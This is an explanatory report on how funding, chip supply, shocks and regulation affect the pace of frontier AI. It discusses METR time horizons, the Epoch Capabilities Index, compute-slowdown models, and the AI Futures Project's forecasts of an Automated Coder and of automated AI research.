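# How money, chips, geopolitics and regulation affect the pace of frontier AI, and how far capability forecasts depend on them

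## What drives frontier AI progress and how its pace is forecast

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Most are language models that a few companies, mainly American and Chinese, train at great expense. Their abilities have improved quickly and fairly steadily, and forecasters extend these trends to estimate when AI will reach a given capability, such as doing all of a software engineer's coding. These estimates, called timelines, are usually probability distributions over dates. The trends depend on chips, buildings, electricity and staff, which grow only because somebody pays for them. A market crash, a war, an export ban or a law can cut those inputs, and forecasters disagree about how much a timeline should change when that happens.

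### From money to models

A frontier model has four inputs: compute, algorithms, researchers and data. Compute is computing power, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP), money or chips. Because chip generations differ in power, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Algorithms are the network's design, the training recipe and the ways of turning extra computation into better answers. Researchers find these methods largely through trial and error, so a laboratory needs compute for experiments as well as for the model it plans to release. Data is the text, code, images and practice problems the model learns from.

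*AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, estimates growth rates for several drivers of AI progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year, and the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while because a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of that stock. At those rates, the share roughly doubles each year, and one run would need every leading AI chip in the world after five to seven years.

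More compute can also make up for some of the shortage of training data. Good human text is getting scarce, but a model can generate many attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. Epoch AI considers compute a tighter limit than data partly for this reason.

Investors, or the profits of a parent company, fund capital expenditure on chips and on data centres with enough power to run them. The AI company then divides the chips between experiments, training and serving customers. Experiments yield better methods. A large training run produces a base model, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful attempts), makes it useful. The company releases the model, customers pay for it, and the revenue helps persuade investors to fund a larger round. A fall in share prices affects investment first and takes time to affect the models, because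 the chips already installed are still available.

Investors matter so much because frontier AI requires so much money. Epoch AI estimates that, if trends continue, the cluster for a leading training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of annual US economic output. AI labs' revenues were tripling each year when Epoch made that projection, and they would have to keep growing quickly to justify the purchase. Epoch lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a break in the trend. It also lists the possibility that AI takes over a substantial part of AI research, which would accelerate progress.

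### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines both sources of progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a company trains this year's model with 3 times last year's compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 3 = 9 times last year's. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's algorithms and 9 times last year's compute.

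Two such years give an 81-fold gain. If compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same gain would take four years. If the freeze also slowed research, because there were fewer chips for experiments, and algorithms improved only twofold a year, it would take more than six. Much of the disagreement about shocks is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth. Epoch AI leans towards the slower one. It argues that the most valuable algorithms have been those that put more compute to use, and that there is some evidence that finding them takes compute, but it calls the point a key uncertainty.

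An estimate of effective compute is only as reliable as the measure used to judge "the same capability". A new method may save a great deal of compute on mathematics but very little on writing, so the estimate can change with the measure.

### Two measures of capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to express a model's ability as a length of human work. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts the same tasks, six times each. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. With t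 for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, it has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

If h = 2 hours and b = 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. So its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it runs, which is usually much shorter. The human used for comparison is something like a new hire who doesn't know the project. The tasks are clean, with success criteria that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. Even within the test suite, a horizon doesn't guarantee success on tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly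 that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its task suite could therefore show only that the best models of that spring had time horizons of around two working days or more. METR (2026) had written in January that it was working to raise this limit, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the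 work calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Forecasts depend more on how fast time horizons grow than on their current level, and the growth rate also seems to be the more robust estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler adjusted the human completion times to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Long extrapolations are also difficult because past doublings may not have been equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and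 validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. A model needs only four benchmark results to be included, and the index can compare old and new models even when no single benchmark suits both. The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to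 one doubling of METR's time horizon.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Small gaps between rivals mean little, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model whenever new results come in, which shifts scores by a point or so. By November 2026, the two models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had taken the top two places. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on tasks drawn from their work.

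The slope has changed once in recent years. Epoch AI calculates that the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Models without that ability have risen by 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds a smaller one in METR's data in October 2024. The two measures agree fairly well. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months. However, the measures are not fully independent, because both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

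### Kinds of shock

A shock here means an event outside the technical trend that changes the inputs to AI progress. It can affect a stock, such as the chips in data centres, or a flow, such as purchases of new chips. A missile or a fire can destroy some of the existing chips, while a credit crunch can stop purchases from growing without damaging any. When a stock normally more than doubles each year, the flow matters more. The table shows an imaginary industry that owns 1 million H100-equivalents and has been growing 2.3-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's rate, ignoring wear and tear.

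| Millions of H100-equivalents | On trend | Half the chips destroyed, later purchases as planned | No chips destroyed, purchases stuck at last year's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shock | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After 1 year | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| After 2 years | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| After 3 years | 12.2 | 11.7 | 2.7 |

Losing half of all chips sets the AI industry back more than flat orders do for some months, but much less after three years. By then, the industry that lost the chips is 4% below trend, while the one whose purchases stopped growing is 78% below. The destruction of a chip factory resembles the second case because, although the damage is to a stock of machinery, AI companies lose the flow of new chips.

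The duration of a slowdown matters for a similar reason. If growth halts for six months and then resumes at its old rate, every later milestone slips by about six months. If growth falls permanently from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in chips takes 5.7 years instead of 2.8, and a hundredfold increase takes 11.4 instead of 5.5. A crash that permanently lowers growth therefore causes longer delays for more distant milestones.

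A shock to one country can affect global AI progress less than it affects that country's companies. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on the ECI, a level that an American model had passed in March, according to Epoch AI's table. If American laboratories had stopped work and Moonshot had continued at its own pace, progress at the frontier would have paused for some months and then resumed. The pause might have been longer than the scores imply, because Epoch AI cautions that there are signs that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize them more heavily for benchmarks. The example also assumes that the follower doesn't depend on the leader's ideas or chips. A shock to all countries at once, such as the loss of a shared supplier, leaves no one to take over the lead.

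### What a forecast assumes

Many of the best-known AI timelines are conditional forecasts, which estimate when something would happen if some assumption held. Readers often mistake them for unconditional forecasts, which estimate when it will happen after accounting for possible financial crashes, wars and laws.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder: an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because the definition depends on what a company would choose, no benchmark score can establish that the milestone has been reached. In 2026 the group made explicit that its dates assume work goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown that postponed the Automated Coder by three years would not show them to be wrong. Before then the group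 had been unclear on this point, and some of its forecasters had made a different assumption from the one its documentation implied. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* instead assumes that present trends in the inputs to AI development continue, which Epoch AI argues they probably will. The report gives no date for general intelligence, because nobody knows how much more scaling that would take or whether it needs new algorithms.

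To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster must also estimate how likely a shock is and what effect it would have. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2029 if there is no serious shock before then, a 25% chance of such a shock, and a 20% chance of reaching the milestone in time if it happens. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can therefore publish different dates if they treat shocks differently.

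### Four views

Four views compete over what a shock would do, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

- Progress follows compute and the money that buys it, so a lasting cut in investment or chip supply would delay advanced capabilities by years.
- Better software, and AI that increasingly does the research itself, can carry progress through a shortage of new chips.
- Existing models already hold much latent ability, which better tools, longer running time or modest further training could bring out even if no company trained a larger model.
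- War could break the trend itself, by cutting off chips, energy or capital on a scale for which most forecasts make no allowance.

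## The view that progress follows compute and money

The first of these four views is that AI has improved because companies have spent more and more on compute, and that progress will slow when they stop increasing that spending. Its supporters value better algorithms mainly because they let developers use more compute. Epoch AI calls compute scaling the key to AI progress and cites Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

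Reasoning models challenge this view because they look like a breakthrough in method. Epoch AI replies that many researchers had expected something like them, that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once the underlying models were large enough, and that its gains also grow with compute. It concedes that nobody could have predicted the size of the jump from earlier results.

The statistical evidence for this view is decent but leaves room for other causes. Across many models with different designs and data, training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. The link is stronger when a single company scales up a fixed training recipe. When journalists reported in 2024 and 2025 that gains from scaling had stalled, Epoch AI checked GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4.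 It beat GPT-4o by about 20% on GPQA. The usual gain is about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, so Epoch AI saw no sign that the trend had broken.

Money affects training compute through the size of clusters, which has contributed more to compute growth than longer runs or faster chips. Training runs seem to have settled at around two months, so companies can't count on extending them further. They can get faster chips by waiting for the next generation, but a larger cluster requires a larger budget, and investment in AI compute has historically grown two- to threefold a year. If budgets stopped growing, most of the growth in compute would stop too.

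### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this view into equations. The first one links compute to capability:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is METR's 50% time horizon in minutes, and C is training compute in FLOP. A is a multiplier for algorithmic quality, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, and the only assumption about it at this stage is that it is smooth.

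The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here t is time in years and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help. If λ were 0.5, a laboratory would need four times the experiment compute to double its pace of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Each improvement raises A and makes the next one harder, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.

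When experiment compute (E) grows steadily, the two effects balance and algorithms (A) improve λ/β times as fast as E grows. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, which means that algorithms there improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows. The model measures growth rates logarithmically, so fourfold growth a year counts as twice as fast as twofold growth.

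Together the two equations give:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

The new symbol ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g as total research compute, the formula becomes:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

The last step is to infer from past growth that ε is constant. Both time horizons and research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, that could happen only if ε was also constant, which makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^ε. If F stays a power law, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons.

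The estimate of ε is 0.454, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would multiply a model's time horizon by 2.8. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Going from a 1-hour horizon to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 4.3 years. If compute growth falls by half, say from fourfold to twofold a year, each doubling takes 14 months and the same increase takes 8.6 years.

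The assumption that training and experiment compute grow together deserves more attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. With that split, a company whose total compute was frozen could double its training compute by cutting experiments from 90% of the total to 80%. By their formula, it would eventually have about 1.8 times the effective compute it would have had without the switch. A second doubling would multiply effective compute by about another 1.5, but a third would reduce it. A company in trouble could therefore hide a freeze for a short time.

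### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for any family of models that share the same algorithms. The lines for different families should have the same slope, because better algorithms shift the line without tilting it. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes share nearly the same training methods.

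Most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were also run on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually runs them. This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²).

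However, the points level off at the top, which a power law shouldn't do, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models grew. Developers of the models behind METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the falling ratio with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's training error from its size and the amount of training data. They replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same error, and the R² rose to 0.949.

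They call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families. It also tests only half of the theory, because algorithms don't change within a family. The chart therefore can't show whether finding better algorithms takes compute, which is the more controversial assumption.

A rough check on that other half is to calculate how fast algorithms must have improved to explain METR's trend, given the growth in compute. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate made by a different method. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

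### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used the company's spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028, then more slowly. They assume that growth after 2030 stays at the rate projected for 2029–30.

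In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend implies. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. It is also a single company's plan, and that company had good reason to show investors ambitious figures.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them happens in the slow period. The table shows a made-up case in which horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that.

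| Doublings still needed | Months on the old trend | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 7 | 49 | 62 | 13 |
| 9 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| 11 | 77 | 118 | 41 |

Requiring higher reliability can also lengthen the delay. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach a month. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it needs two more doublings, which in the table can increase the delay from 13 months to 27.

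### When funding stops growing

OpenAI still projects that its spending will rise every year. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, asked what happens if spending reaches a ceiling. He compared the systems used to train frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, the frontier models of 2024 were trained on about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. The raw computing power of these systems rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

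Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets account for the rest. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion each, and Nesov put the Abilene system at $22–28 billion. If costs keep rising at this pace, a training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. Epoch AI's estimate for a leading cluster in 2030 is far lower, at $200 billion, which would be easier for investors to fund.

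Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement remains, so growth is 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. If growth in all research compute slowed by as much, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 26 months under the formula of Whitfill and colleagues, and the horizon would take about 16 years to grow from 1 hour to 167 hours.

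The second increase might also achieve less than the first. Nesov calculated that a 2028 model that activates only a small part of its network at a time could use 1,400 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. The largest datasets developers had disclosed when he wrote held about 40 trillion, and repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point.

Readers of his post disputed the figure of 1.4. One pointed out that if demand stopped growing, chip designers would lose much of their profit margin and chips would become cheaper. Nesov answered that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. The assumption that spending stays flat matters more. If budgets grew by 10% a year, compute would grow about 1.54-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

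Another commenter agreed that a slowdown was coming but expected its effects to take longer to appear. Companies need time to learn how to use their largest clusters, and they can get more out of their existing chips and staff when they aren't constantly expanding. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half even if all growth in compute and hiring stopped immediately. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research adjusts to slower compute growth within months. If the commenter is right, their formula predicts a slowdown too early. Neither forecast accounts for the lead times of chip plants and power supplies, which could slow growth even if funding continues.

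### Objections and replies

The model's most obvious gap is researchers. Experiment compute is the only input in the second equation, so doubling the research staff would change nothing. Whitfill and colleagues reply that the same investment pays for staff and chips, so growth in both would probably slow together. They also work out a version that includes researchers and gives them about twice the weight of experiment compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. In this version, if that continued while compute growth fell by half, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

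This reply works for human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, but it is much weaker if AI does the research. If compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow six- to sevenfold a year to make up the difference, according to the extended formula. No company can hire that fast, but AI models that multiply each researcher's output might achieve that growth for a time.

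The forecast also depends on F remaining a power law well beyond the data, and the bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen chart suggests it might not. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for diminishing returns and reran the forecast, the delays grew. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability slipped by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. If returns diminish, each further step needs more compute, so a compute slowdown causes a longer delay. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

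The third objection is that the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software so effectively that progress speeds up without additional chips. This can't happen if experiment compute is the only input to research, however good the AI researchers become. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable. They present their forecast as valid only if compute is the bottleneck or until such an acceleration begins. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that nobody can use its dates as evidence against a software-driven acceleration. How far algorithmic progress depends on compute is an empirical question, and estimates differ widely.

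### Time horizons and compute since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast implied, and the change had already begun when Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. METR had just measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

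METR's November update went well past that. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the growth in task length.

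A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. At OpenAI, time horizons and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the formula would give this result only if research compute also grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI projected that it would keep growing at roughly the old rate. Nesov's hardware figures show no acceleration either. They imply growth of about 3.7-fold a year between the 2022 and 2024 training systems and 3.3-fold a year between the 2024 system and the one planned for 2026. These figures are plans and estimates, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a threefold discrepancy.

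Defenders of the compute view attribute the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which used to take up a tiny share of training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than their total. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post whose full title gives growth as "10x/Year", predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of the budget. A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* called this a one-time effect that might bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026 and may still come, but each further quarter of fast growth makes the explanation less convincing.

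The rival explanation is that AI now does much of the research. METR spent months investigating this at Anthropic with access to internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If this is right, an explanation of progress has to include research labour as well as compute and money, at least at Anthropic.

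Even so, compute plays a large role in Cotra's (2026) *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, or about ten times once the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is included. On these assumptions, making research labour ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, because the supply of chips limits the gain.

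There is also a dispute about how well the horizons reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on the work that employees at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Closing the 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. If compute growth fell to half its old rate and the formula held, it would take almost six years.

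None of this tests the central prediction, which is about what happens when compute growth slows. OpenAI's projections don't show a slowdown until about 2028, and so far companies have kept adding chips while AI's contribution to research has grown.

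## The view that software and automated research can carry progress through a shock

A company that can't buy more chips can still use the ones it has to look for better algorithms. The second view holds that AI is taking over enough of this work to change how a shock would affect progress. Better models add research labour without any hiring, and that labour finds better algorithms, which gives progress a source of growth that needs no new hardware.

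Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop. AI systems that score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and raises the score again. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate while compute stays fixed. A laboratory in a chip shortage could manage with a weaker loop, since it would only need to keep progress near its old pace.

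### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, presents a detailed model of this loop. The model measures capability in effective compute and has three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tasks that still need people slow the rest, so total coding labour rises modestly at first and steeply near the end. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, defined in the model as AI that would let a company remove all its human coders, use 5% of its compute to run AI coders, and go as fast as it would have with human coders and no AI.

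The second stage is about research taste, the project's term for judgement in setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. If chips are scarce, taste is more useful, because a company can't run many more experiments however quickly it writes them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.

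After that, AI improves itself. Ideas get harder to find, but the AI's research taste also gets better. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, without extra chips or better coding. With Eli Lifland's median settings of December 2025, taste improves slightly too slowly for this, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, four doublings would take 32 months, compared with 24 at a constant pace, which is still rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. The doublings speed up in 38% of simulations. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls and AI needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

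Software accounts for most of the progress towards general AI in most of the project's simulations, which is the model's best support for this view. But the timing of a shock matters, because a company that lost its chip supply during the first stage could write code quickly but would have too few chips for experiments, and it would still depend on human research taste.

### The uplift forecast

The full model has 33 parameters, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also presents a version with three. This version is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Lifland and colleagues assume that (uplift − 1), which measures what AI adds, grows exponentially.

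Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for AI's contribution (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. On these estimates, AI's contribution must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

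| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | early 2030 |

A large error in the estimate of present uplift would shift the forecast date of the Automated Coder by about a year. A shock would affect how fast uplift grows, and halving that speed would delay the Automated Coder by almost two years.

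The full model gives earlier dates than this shortcut because its S-shaped curve makes uplift grow faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and because it includes AI's help with research before then. The three forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement, and by August their distributions for the Automated Coder were quite different.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
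|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree most about how late the milestone could come. Kokotajlo leaves a 10% chance that it comes after April 2030, while Lifland leaves a 10% chance that it comes after about 2070.

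All three have since moved to earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They take this to imply that AI accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given that less than a 4% chance.

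### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

To produce a date, the full model needs a figure for how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Nobody can measure that, so the forecasters estimate it from three trends, which they call anchors.

The original anchor was METR's time horizon. It has the best data, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. It's also unclear whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and changing this assumption alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

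For the uplift anchor, the forecasters enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI could do all the coding. According to the AI Futures Project, this anchor gets the most weight because the threshold is clearer and the trend is probably closer to a plain exponential. The revenue anchor uses the leading AI company's annualized revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters guess what that revenue would be when the company reached the milestone. Their median for current revenue growth is five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because they expect a slowdown.

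Kokotajlo set the parameters for each anchor without calculating the results, and the three dates came out close together. He took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one. He made all the guesses himself, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards answers they already believed. The anchors also determine only how much effective compute is needed. The same model then calculates when AI will reach each amount, using the same projections of compute and staff, so a shock that made those projections wrong would delay all three dates.

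Revenue would be a particularly poor guide to AI capabilities during a financial crisis. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's update objected that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its coders, and that much of 2026's revenue came from pilot projects and supplier-financed commitments. In a crash, revenue could instead understate capabilities, falling while the models stayed just as capable.

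### How much AI already speeds up coders

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for the present uplift is a compromise between sources that disagree. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which suggests a higher number for coding alone.

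The estimated doubling time depends even more on staff self-reports. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth.

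If employees always exaggerated AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right. But the exaggeration may have grown, and the two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. If true uplift in the second survey was 2 and the first figure was accurate, (uplift − 1) doubled only twice in those seven months instead of 3.6 times. Developers can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with it.

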